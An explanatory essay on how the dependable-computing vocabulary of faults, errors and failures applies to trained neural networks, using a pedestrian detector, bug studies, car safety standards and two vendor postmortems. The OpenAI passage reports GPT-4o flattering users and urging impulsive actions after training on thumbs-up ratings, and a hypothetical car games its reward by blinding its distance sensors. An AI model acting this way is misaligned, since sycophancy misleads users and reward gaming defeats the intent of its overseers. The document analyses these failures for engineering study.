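# Faults, errors and failures in learned models: how far the taxonomy of dependable computing applies

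## The vocabulary of faults, errors and failures, and how a model is trained

Dependable computing is the branch of engineering that deals with computer systems people have to rely on, such as flight controls, telephone exchanges and radiation therapy machines. In its vocabulary, a fault causes an error, and an error may lead to a failure. Engineers try to prevent faults, remove them, tolerate them and forecast their effects. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of these terms.

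Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr drew their examples from circuits, hand-written programs and human operators. A neural network gets its behavior from training data instead, and engineers disagree about what a fault in a network would be, where it would lie, and whether the four responses still work on it. IFIP Working Group 10.4, the international working group on dependable computing, met in Lithuania in May, and its report, *The Past Shapes the Future* (2026), says AI is now "the central challenge" for the field.

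### Where the terms came from

Shrivastava (1985), in the *Introduction* to a volume on reliable computer systems, remarked that people often use "fault", "error" and "failure" interchangeably. Specialists were more careful, but they defined the terms differently. Parhami (1988), in *From Defects to Failures*, described two rival schemes. In the scheme of Randell's group at Newcastle, failure came last. A fault produced an error in the state of a system, and the error could lead the system to fail. Avižienis at first put failure at the beginning. In his 1982 scheme, a physical failure caused a logical fault, the fault caused an error in the information, and the sequence ended in a crash. Two engineers could therefore agree on what had happened in a broken computer but disagree about which event was the failure. Parhami himself wanted six terms, running from defect to failure. "Reliability"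 was also ambiguous, since it meant both a precise statistical measure and a general quality. In 1982 Laprie proposed "dependability" for the general quality, and this became the name of the field.

Defining these terms took more than twenty years. In 1980 a joint committee on "Fundamental Concepts and Terminology" brought together the IEEE Computer Society's committee on fault-tolerant computing and IFIP (International Federation for Information Processing) Working Group 10.4, established that October. Seven position papers followed in 1982, and in 1985 Laprie published a synthesis that is the direct ancestor of the 2004 text. Laprie (1992), in *Dependability*, aimed to give clear and widely acceptable definitions in five languages. The book also added security to the scheme, along with faults that people introduce on purpose. Work on the 2004 version began in 1995. Among other changes,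 that version distinguished a single failure from an unacceptable run of failures, which is important for systems that nobody expects to be perfect.

Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, later called the terminology widely accepted by the international community. He was not a neutral judge, and control engineers, for example, define the words differently. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation in some property of the system, and a failure as a permanent interruption of the system's ability to do its job. A detector that misses one pedestrian and finds the next has failed by the 2004 paper's definition but not by IFAC's.

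### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues define a *system* as anything that interacts with other things, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. Those other things are its environment, and the *boundary* is where the system and its environment meet. A system consists of components, each of which is also a system, down to the level where any further internal structure is of no interest. The *function* of a system is what people intend it to do, and the functional *specification* describes that function. *Service* is the system's behavior as its users perceive it, and a user may be a person or another machine.

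A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, meaning that it no longer implements the system's function. Usually the system has violated its specification, but a system that meets its specification can still fail if the specification describes the function badly. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. (Statisticians use the word differently, for the gap between a prediction and the truth.) A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Randell (2004), in *Facing Up to Faults*, summarised the three as event, state and cause.

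A fault is defined as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error because naming a fault is partly a decision about where to end the explanation. Every cause has a cause of its own, so one can always ask why the programmer slipped or why the chip broke. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, explained that the concept of a fault serves to stop this regress, and that where to stop depends on who is looking. A repair shop may stop at the bad circuit board, while a semiconductor physicist will want to know what happened inside the chip.

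An ordinary software bug shows how faults, errors and failures are related. Suppose a programmer at a bank writes a routine to count the days between two dates and forgets leap years. This fault is *dormant* for most pairs of dates, because the count still comes out right. Then a customer takes out a loan from January 1 to March 1, 2028. This input *activates* the fault, and a variable in the routine holds 59 instead of 60. That wrong value is an error. It *propagates* when the interest routine multiplies by it and makes a second variable wrong. When the wrong sum reaches the customer's statement, the bank's system has failed. If a later step had overwritten the number, or a second count had exposed it, there would have been an error but no failure.

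Which event counts as the failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. The day counter is itself a system, and it fails when it passes 59 to the interest routine. That failure is a fault for the interest routine and for the banking system that contains them both. If the customer's accounting software then reads in the statement, the bank's failure becomes a fault for the customer. The chain of faults and failures also extends backward. Avižienis and colleagues, in their earlier report, start it with the programmer, whose failure to write the correct instruction leaves a dormant fault in the program. Randell cautioned that a component's failure is not necessarily a fault for the system around it. Many systems keep working with a failed component that they do not need.

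The leap-year bug is what Avižienis and colleagues call a *solid* fault, because anyone who knows the dates that activate it can reproduce it. Most faults that survive in large programs are *elusive*. They become active only under complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests that occur rarely and are hard to reproduce.

### Kinds of fault

The 2004 paper classifies faults from eight viewpoints, each of which divides them into two classes. The table below lists the viewpoints and shows how each applies to three faults: the leap-year bug, a cosmic ray that flips one bit in computer memory, and a script that an intruder runs to break into a system.

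| Viewpoint | The two classes | Leap-year bug | Cosmic ray | Break-in script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | development / operational | development | operational | operational |
| System boundary | internal / external | internal | external | external |
| Cause | natural / human-made | human-made | natural | human-made |
| Dimension | hardware / software | software | hardware | software |
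| Objective | malicious / non-malicious | non-malicious | – | malicious |
| Intent | deliberate / non-deliberate | non-deliberate | – | – |
| Capability | accidental / incompetence | accidental | – | – |
| Persistence | permanent / transient | permanent | transient | transient |

Eight two-way divisions give 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Most of them make no sense. For example, a fault caused by a cosmic ray cannot result from an objective or from incompetence. The taxonomy lists 31 combinations as likely to occur, in three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults (all faults that affect hardware) and interaction faults (all faults that originate outside the system).

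Sorting faults is useful because different faults call for different defenses. The leap-year bug stays in the program until someone corrects it, and running the program again gives the same wrong count. After the cosmic ray, running it again will probably give the correct result. The break-in script also comes from outside the system, but a person aims it, and it usually works only because the system already contains a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. The defender is responsible for closing the vulnerability, whoever wrote the script.

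*Threats to dependability*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa that follows the 2004 paper, defines software faults as those affecting programs or data, so the "software" row covers more than instructions. A fault can also be deliberate without being malicious, as when developers make a trade-off to save money or gain speed. Often nobody recognizes such a decision as a fault until the system has behaved unacceptably.

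How much each group of faults matters depends on the kind of system. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell) gives rough shares for failures caused by non-malicious faults. Development faults caused about 60% of these failures in computer systems such as transaction processors and back-end servers, but only 15–20% in larger, controlled systems such as airliners and the telephone network. In the larger systems, human interaction caused 40–50%, though the paper notes that interaction faults often trace back to development as well.

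### Four means

The 2004 paper calls a system *dependable* if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A single failure does not disqualify a system, but when its failures are too frequent or too severe, it has suffered a *dependability failure*. Avižienis and colleagues divide the ways of avoiding dependability failures into four groups.

*Fault prevention* keeps faults from entering the system. The bank might require its programmers to use one well-tested library for all date calculations.

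*Fault removal* reduces the number and severity of faults already in the system. Developers check whether the system meets stated conditions, diagnose the faults that prevent it from doing so, correct them, and check again in case the corrections caused new problems. Testing requires a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which testers call the oracle problem. For development faults, the reference is generally the specification.

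*Fault tolerance* means avoiding failures even though faults are present. Typically the system detects an error and recovers from it, for instance by returning to a saved earlier state, or it has enough redundancy to correct the error immediately. Three identical computers that vote on each result will outvote one with a broken chip, but voting won't correct the leap-year bug because all three contain it. Engineers need separately designed versions to tolerate that bug. The *coverage* of a mechanism is the probability that it works, given that the fault or error has occurred.

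*Fault forecasting* estimates how many faults a system has, how many more will arise, and what their consequences are likely to be. One method is to test the system on inputs in the proportions expected in real use, called its *operational profile*, and count the failures.

Prevention and tolerance deliver dependable service, while removal and forecasting justify confidence in it by showing that the specifications are adequate and that the system is likely to meet them. Removing a bug also improves the program, but removal is presumably in the second pair because most of the work is verification, which is how developers learn what they have built. The authors also group the four differently: prevention and removal aim at a system without faults, while tolerance and forecasting are for managing a system that has them. They expected none of the four to succeed completely. Prevention lets some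 faults through, removal misses some of these and occasionally adds new ones, and the mechanisms for tolerance can contain faults themselves, so engineers need all four together.

### How a model is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. A network that detects pedestrians, for example, takes an image as input, in the form of a long list of brightness values. It multiplies these values by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation to each sum, and repeats this through many layers to produce a score between 0 and 1 for "there is a pedestrian here". People choose the *architecture*, meaning the number of layers and the connections between them, but not the weights, which start out random, so the scores are worthless at first.

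Training needs *data*: in this case, many thousands of images that people have labeled as showing a pedestrian or not. It also needs a *loss*, a formula that turns each wrong or hesitant answer into a penalty. A common choice, for an image that does show a pedestrian, is the negative natural logarithm of the score. A score of 0.9 then costs about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The quantity that training tries to make small is the average penalty over all N examples,

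L(w) = (1/N) × [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓ_N(w)],

where w stands for all the weights together and ℓ₁(w) is the penalty on the first image. Because L is an average, a kind of scene that makes up one image in fifty supplies one fiftieth of its terms.

The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

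w_new = w_old − η × (slope of L at w_old),

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developers pick. In practice the program estimates the slope from a small batch of images at a time and repeats the step many thousands of times. When the developers stop it, they freeze the weights. Architecture and frozen weights together fix a function from images to scores, and that function is the *trained model*. The developers also pick a threshold, say 0.5, above which a score counts as a detection, and they try the model on test images that they kept out of training.

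Few teams today start from random weights. More often they take a model that someone else has trained on a large general collection of data and continue the same training procedure on a smaller collection of their own, which is called *fine-tuning*. This saves labor and computing, but a team may then deploy a model whose original training data it has never seen. Large language models are trained in much the same way, except that in the first stage the next piece of text serves as the label.

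By the end of training, people have written the training program and the formula for the loss, labeled the images, and picked the settings. Nobody has written the rule by which the finished model tells a pedestrian from a lamppost. That rule lies in the values of millions of weights, or billions in a large model, and each weight got its value from a long series of small arithmetical steps. With the bank's program, one could ask the programmer what a line was meant to do and compare the answer with the line, but nobody had such an intention for any single weight.

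### A pedestrian detector

In a hypothetical example, a carmaker orders a pedestrian detector. The specification allows the detector to miss at most 1% of pedestrians. The supplier trains a network and tests it on 10,000 images, each showing one pedestrian.

| Test images | Number | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users at dusk | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All others | 9,800 | 20 | 0.2% |
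| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The detector has narrowly met its specification, but it misses two in five wheelchair users at dusk, nearly two hundred times the rate for everyone else.

Much of the vocabulary applies directly. If the function is to detect pedestrians, each of the 100 misses is a failure that comes with no warning signal. On the road, each miss would be a fault for the car that contains the detector. Each miss resulted from an error somewhere in the network's computation, which appeared at the last layer as a score below the threshold. There has been no dependability failure by the agreed figure of 1%, although a wheelchair user might well dispute that this figure measures the right thing.

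The chain should lead from an error back to the fault that caused it. In the bank example, it led to one line of code that a programmer could correct in a minute. In the detector example, the processor multiplied correctly, the training program had no bug, no intruder touched the data, and the weights came from the procedure the developers meant to run, so it is unclear what the fault is.

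## The view that the fault lies in the code, data and settings used to train the model

Many software engineers treat a trained model like a compiled program and look for the fault in what people got wrong while producing it. A programmer who finds a bug corrects the source code and compiles it again, rather than editing the machine code. For a neural network, the source would be the training data, the training program, and the settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate, while the weights would be the compiled output.

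*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines a machine-learning bug as "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that makes the system's actual condition differ from the required one. The imperfection may lie in the data, the learning program, or the framework, a library such as PyTorch that supplies ready-made training routines. The survey leaves the model off this list because it defines the model as what the other three produce. Just before the definition, it also uses "bug" for the difference between existing and required behavior. Avižienis and colleagues would call that difference a failure and the imperfection behind it a fault.

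With this definition, testers know where to look for a fault, but finding it can still be hard. Zhang and colleagues note that low accuracy typically results from the data, program and framework together, and that a mistake in one spreads to the others more readily than in ordinary software.

### What developers report as faults

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) classifies faults that occur in practice. The researchers read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum discussions from GitHub and Stack Overflow, only 149 of which concerned a fault specific to deep learning. They then interviewed 20 developers and academics, who supplied another 226 examples. The taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five branches: the structure of the model, the shape and format of inputs, training (the largest branch), the use of graphics processors,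 and calls to the framework.

The table combines the five most common faults from the written sources with the five most common from the interviews. A *tensor* is an array of numbers, and *preprocessing* means steps such as rescaling brightness values before training.

| Fault | GitHub and Stack Overflow | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Missing preprocessing | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong tensor shape | 21 | 5 |
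| Wrong input shape for a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong preprocessing | 2 | 15 |
| Suboptimal network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels for training data | 1 | 12 |
| Wrong use of the framework | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong input shape for a method | 6 | 0 |

The two columns differ so much because a stranger on a forum can spot a wrong tensor shape in a few lines of code, but can't see that half of someone's labels are wrong. Many training faults also give no warning. One interviewee had loaded data with its channels in the wrong position, and the program still ran. When Humbatova and colleagues showed the taxonomy to 21 other developers, 95% had met problems with training data, and 78% of the ratings of the effort needed to find and fix such problems were "high".

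None of the 92 types concerns a weight that changed after training. Some researchers alter weights in finished networks to check whether a set of tests detects the planted faults, and Humbatova and colleagues call such faults "very artificial". Both points fit the view that faults belong to the production process, but they are weak evidence, since developers seldom inspect individual weights and would hardly recognize a wrong one.

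Most people who build on language models today don't train them, and the mix of faults has changed as a result. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) classified bugs in 1,268 posts and code samples about *agents*, which are language models connected to tools such as web search. Data-format bugs made up 2.2% of the total, compared with 25% in an earlier study of deep-learning systems, and Islam and colleagues attribute the drop to the use of pre-trained models. The most common type was the logic bug, such as a missing condition or the wrong function for the task, at 22.6% on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub. Their "model bug" category covers developers who ask a model for something it cannot do, such as an image from a chat model, so the mistake there is also the developer's, in choosing the wrong component.

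Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, drew 385 faults from 40 agent projects and sorted them into 34 types. The types fall into four branches: infrastructure (155 faults, 72 of which concern software dependencies and installation), reasoning and control (86), context and memory (67), and tools (62). These counts add up to 370, not 385. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was data that was not in the format the receiving program required. Of 145 practitioners surveyed, 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered.

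These counts come from faults that developers could find and fix. Shah and colleagues worked from closed reports and accepted corrections, and treated reports that nobody could reproduce as noise. Humbatova and colleagues used only forum questions with an accepted answer. An agent's occasional bad answer with no identifiable cause is unlikely to enter either collection. The studies are therefore good evidence about faults in the surrounding software and in training, but they don't show what share of a model's wrong outputs those faults explain.

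### New faults and familiar failures

A learned component can have faults that a hand-written program cannot, but it may still fail in the same way. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argued this for cars in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires engineers to trace how faults lead to failures that could hurt someone.

Salay and colleagues set aside faults that only look new. If a neuron in a working network randomly changes its connections, the cause is a conventional fault in the software that runs the network. Faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set are new, but they argue that these can only raise the error rate of the finished component, so that it gives an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures take this form, so the standard's existing analysis of failures applies, and engineers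 mainly need new tools for finding the faults.

On this view, even strange behavior results from a fault in the code, data or settings used to train the model. For example, a car trained with penalties for driving too close to other cars might exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance. The fault is in the reward function, the formula that scores the car's behavior during training.

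The argument succeeds partly because "an incorrect output for some input" is a broad category. Two pedestrian detectors can share this failure mode and both miss 1% of pedestrians, but if one misses them at random and the other misses mostly wheelchair users at dusk, a safety engineer would treat the two very differently. Salay and colleagues are right that the car around the detector faces a familiar kind of failure, but their argument does not cover how the failures are distributed over inputs.

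*Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft and Harvard, mixes faults with failures. It lists 11 failures that an attacker causes and 6 unintended ones, including "common corruptions", where a system can't handle tilted, zoomed or noisy images, and "incomplete testing", where nobody tested it in realistic conditions. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, objected that some entries were failure modes of a component, while others belonged to the process of developing it and could cause the first kind. Jones (2019), in the same discussion, thought little of this was new, since learned models are essentially programs and programs go wrong.

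Pai gave no examples, but suppose a detector misses pedestrians in tilted images, and the supplier never tested it on any. Under the Microsoft list, the misses and the lack of testing are two failure modes. Under the 2004 vocabulary, only the misses are failures, and the lack of testing explains why nobody removed their cause before delivery. The carmaker needs to know about the misses to decide what the brakes should do, while the supplier needs to know about the lack of testing, though more tests alone would not change the detector's output. The intentional half of the list has the same problem. "Poisoning", in which an attacker plants bad training data, is a malicious development fault, whereas "model stealing" is a loss of confidentiality and so closer to a failure.

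### Hardware and serving software

The taxonomy of dependable computing applies unchanged to the hardware that runs a finished model. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the memory that holds the detector's weights, engineers can compare the memory with the saved file, find the number that changed, and reload it. The saved file is an exact reference because the trained model defines the function the hardware should compute, whether or not that function detects pedestrians well.

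The same holds for serving software, the programs that run a model for its users. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) covers 929 bugs in such programs. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025), a study of 313 bug fixes in two language-model libraries, attributes most cases of bugs escaping testing to inadequate tests, including inadequate ways of telling right outputs from wrong ones. Training also depends on the machinery it runs on, and *L4* (2025) sorts 428 failed training jobs on one platform, which used an average of 941 processors each, by symptom and root cause. However, it is often hard to work back from a symptom to its cause. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025), nearly every common root cause could lead to any of the four most common symptoms, which ranged from a crash to poor performance.

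In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time, all in the serving software. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one of the more likely tokens.

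| | Routing | Server configuration | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Logic that sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs | A wrong configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips | A bug in the compiler for TPU chips, affecting a fast approximate search for the likeliest tokens |
| Error | A request in progress on the wrong server | High probabilities for tokens that should rarely appear | The likeliest token missing from the candidates |
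| Failure | A worse answer | Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or broken code | A worse answer, on some requests only |

The compiler bug had been dormant for months. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token occasionally disappeared, and they added a workaround. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been masking a deeper bug, in which the approximate search sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The symptoms changed depending on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Avižienis and colleagues would have called this an elusive fault. Anthropic switched to an exact search, which was slightly slower.

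The routing fault began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the fault active far more often, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of those requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The company's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Many errors therefore never became failures, which made the faults harder to find.

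Anthropic holds its three hardware platforms to "strict equivalence standards", so engineers could judge a server by whether it ran the model as intended, without needing to understand the weights.

### A fault in the training signal

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The problem was in the updated model itself, which was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began withdrawing the update the next day, which took about 24 hours.

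OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the sycophancy to the last stage of training, reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreement. The company believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

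The case fits the chain of faults and failures if one treats training as a separate system. The balance of reward signals was a fault in that system, and training failed when it produced a model that OpenAI didn't want. This failure was in turn a fault in ChatGPT. A user's message activated it, the network gave too much probability to an agreeable reply, and the user received flattery. These replies violated a written standard, because OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

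OpenAI might have removed the fault before release, but its evidence was mixed. The automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, while some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the good results.

The rollback showed that the behavior had arrived with the update, but not which of the update's changes caused it. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs data, so the fault here is an "adjudged or hypothesized" cause.

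A later post-mortem shows how much easier diagnosis is when it requires no retraining. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a month of complaints about its coding tool to three changes to the product around the model. One was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from a session instead of deleting it once. Another was a decision to have the model reason less by default so that users would wait less. This was a deliberate but non-malicious fault, which the company later called "the wrong tradeoff". The third was an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with it, but when engineers later removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, one evaluation showed a 3% drop from this instruction.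 They could run that experiment without changing the model's weights, whereas testing the effect of removing a reward signal would have required training the model again.

### Diagnosing the pedestrian detector

An engineer who holds this view would begin by examining the supplier's training data for the detector. Suppose that only 60 of the 60,000 training images show wheelchair users at dusk, although such images make up 2% of the test set. Those 60 images supply one thousandth of the terms in the loss. Even if the network gave each a score of 0.1, for a penalty of 2.3, together they would add only 0.0023 to the average loss. The network could therefore reach a very low training loss while still getting these images wrong.

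Humbatova and colleagues list this fault as unbalanced training data. In the 2004 scheme it is a human-made, non-malicious development fault, introduced when someone decided where and when to collect images. It stayed dormant until a wheelchair user crossed a road at dusk.

The supplier can check the diagnosis by adding 1,200 images of wheelchair users at dusk, which brings such images to about 2% of the training set, and training again with nothing else changed. If the misses in the test fall from 80 to 10, the imbalance was very probably the cause. If they hardly fall, the engineers check other possible causes, such as a preprocessing step that loses detail in dark images, or annotators who labeled wheelchair users as cyclists. Whatever they find, the remedy is to correct the data, code or settings and train again.

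### When nobody made a mistake

This view has difficulty explaining failures when engineers find no fault in the code, data or settings. The detector will still miss some pedestrians even if the labels are right, the code has no bugs, and the training images are a fair sample of the roads. Salay and colleagues explain that a training set is always a subset of the inputs a component may receive, and that rare, dangerous cases can have few examples even in a representative set. They conclude that engineers must assume a learned component will fail periodically.

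They also note that training on the same data can produce a different model each time. If the supplier trains the detector twice with different random starting weights, each version might miss 1% of pedestrians, but not the same ones. The second version may detect a man whom the first misses. Both versions came from the same code, data and settings, so none of these explains the difference. One could count the starting weights as a setting and blame them for the miss, but no engineer could have known that they would cause it, and with the other weights the detector would have missed somebody else.

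The definition by Zhang and colleagues avoids part of the problem because it measures a system against its required conditions. Under this definition, a detector that stays within its 1% limit has no bug, and a single wrong prediction does not necessarily indicate one, although it is still a failure for the person in the road. But the original detector has no bug either, unless someone adds a specific requirement for wheelchair users.

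A second difficulty is that developers recognize some of these faults only when a different design scores higher. Humbatova and colleagues interviewed someone who had assumed that his team's network needed at least four layers in each half, then found that half as many worked better. Their taxonomy counts this as "suboptimal network structure", but nobody could have found the fault beforehand by comparing the network with a specification. If a model is faulty whenever a different design scores higher, almost every model has a fault, since some other choice of layers or data would almost always improve it a little.

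Defenders can reply that identifying faults has always required judgment, and that it is sensible to end the search for causes at one people can change. This is a fair reply when there is something to compare the model with. Anthropic's engineers could compare a server with the model it was meant to run, and OpenAI could go back to the previous GPT-4o. The carmaker has no earlier detector that found wheelchair users at dusk. If retraining on better data still leaves misses that no one can trace to a mistake, "fault in the training process" just means that the model isn't good enough. Safety engineers in the car industry call that an *insufficiency* rather than a fault, and they place it in the model.

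## The view that the fault is a weakness in the trained model, set off by certain inputs

Safety engineers in the car industry start from the finished detector and ask what it can't do. If it gives low scores to wheelchair users at dusk, it has a weakness, whether or not anyone at the supplier made a mistake. The weakness does no harm until a wheelchair user appears at dusk, and the carmaker has to plan for that case.

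### Burton's causal chain

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapts the 2004 chain to fit this idea. A limitation in the training data or the architecture causes an insufficiency in the trained model. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency, and the model gives an erroneous output. A post-processing step may catch this output, for example by comparing it with radar data. If it doesn't, the output can lead to an unsafe action, which Burton counts as a safety-related failure.

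| 2004 paper | Burton's model | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the fault | Limit in the training data or architecture | Only 60 of 60,000 training images show wheelchair users at dusk |
| Dormant fault | Insufficiency | The model tends to give such images low scores |
| Activation | Triggering condition | A wheelchair user crosses the road at dusk |
| Error | Erroneous output that post-processing may still correct | A score of 0.3 |
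| Failure | Unsafe action | The car does not brake |

The triggering condition is not a second fault. Neither the wheelchair user nor the bank customer who borrowed money from January 1 to March 1 has done anything wrong.

Burton uses the chain to analyze a pedestrian recognition function, and the results show that identifying the insufficiency behind a miss helps in choosing a remedy. One detector may miss people because small changes in an image flip its answer, which Burton calls a lack of robustness. For this, Burton suggests adversarial training, in which developers train the model on images altered to fool it. Another detector may miss people because it learned too little about some kinds of pedestrian, which is a lack of generalization. Here the suggested remedies are a more balanced training set and comparison with other sensors once the car is on the road. For false alarms that arise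 because the roads have changed since training, Burton lists no design-time remedy, but only a mechanism that recognizes unfamiliar inputs during operation.

### The safety contract

To judge whether a model is safe enough, engineers also need a statement of what it owes its users. Burton writes this as a contract:

for every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M_S(i))

Here, I is the set of all possible inputs. A(i) is true when the input meets certain assumptions about the surroundings and the equipment. M_S(i) is the output of the machine-learning system, including any post-processing, and G is true when that output meets the guarantees. The arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must be too.

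For the pedestrian detector, A(i) could be "the image comes from a clean, working camera and shows a pedestrian within 50 meters", and G could be "the score is at least 0.5". Missing someone at 80 meters would not break this contract, but missing even one person at 30 meters would, and the detector missed 100 people in its test.

Burton expects no realistic system to come with a proof of this contract, and replaces it with a probabilistic condition:

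[sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G are both true] / [sum of P(i) over inputs where A is true] ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability that input i occurs where the system is meant to operate, so P is an operational profile. AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable probability that the system keeps its guarantee when the assumptions hold. With the carmaker's limit of 1% misses, AC is 0.99.

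Suppose that all 10,000 test images meet the assumptions. If wheelchair users at dusk make up 2% of real encounters, as they do in the test, the left side is 9,900/10,000 = 0.99, and the detector passes. If they make up 5% in a town with a large rehabilitation clinic, the left side becomes

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.998 ≈ 0.978,

and the same detector fails. Nothing in the model has changed, only P. Burton concedes that nobody can fully know P for a system as complex as a self-driving car, so engineers have to substitute a failure rate measured in tests. The difficulty is not peculiar to learned models. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that much of what people call an AI problem comes from operating in an open world, where developers of any system, learned or hand-written, can't foresee every situation.

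Contracts can also state what the overall figure of 1% leaves out. Burton's list of possible guarantees includes an equal distribution of errors across kinds of input and a maximum number of errors in a row. The carmaker could add a second contract whose assumptions cover only wheelchair users at dusk. The detector meets its guarantee for 60% of them, so it would fail this contract in any town.

### Malfunction and insufficiency in the car standards

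The car industry has separate standards for malfunctions and for functions that were inadequate from the start. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, assumes that the intended function is safe and covers hardware and software faults that make the car deviate from it. It applies, for example, if a broken memory chip corrupts the detector's weights.

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) addresses cars that cause danger although nothing in them has broken. It covers two kinds of *functional insufficiency*. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit in technical capability, such as a sensor with too short a range. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behavior. A triggering condition has to activate either kind. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle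 ahead and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance made the sign look like a vehicle. When an insufficiency in a single component becomes active, ISO calls the result an *output insufficiency*, which may or may not lead to hazardous behavior by the whole car.

The pedestrian detector arguably has both forms. It performs badly on wheelchair users at dusk, and its specification allows this because the 1% limit applies to all pedestrians together.

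ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning faults of design rather than of wear or chance, but it treats them separately because they require different measures. An insufficiency would count as a fault under the 2004 paper's definition, which covers any adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but engineers who look only for deviations from the specification won't find this kind of cause.

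In December 2024, ISO combined the two standards for use with AI in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). Engineers adapt ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions of an AI system and extend ISO 21448 to handle insufficiencies, using a causal model of where the insufficiencies come from. The new document was needed partly because ISO 21448 covers only functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance falls outside ISO 21448 but inside ISO/PAS 8800.

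ISO describes the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 as unsafe behavior due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a network that recognizes traffic signs. In this example, an "AI error" can result from a functional insufficiency in the learned component, a random hardware failure, or a systematic fault in the platform that runs it. So "fault" keeps its older meaning of something wrong with the machinery, "insufficiency" means a weakness in the model, and either can cause an error.

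Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that the new specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the AI model, while ISO 26262 still covers a hand-written step that prepares the model's inputs. ISO defines an AI model as something that makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues find this phrase useful because it excludes programs that only follow predefined rules.

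ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open how good the model has to be. Hawkins derives such a requirement from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles: the network must detect a stop sign within 80 meters in 95% of video frames. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 takes this step for granted, which nobody can yet do for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. In Burton's terms, the specification explains how to argue that a model reaches AC, but not how to derive AC from an acceptable number of accidents.

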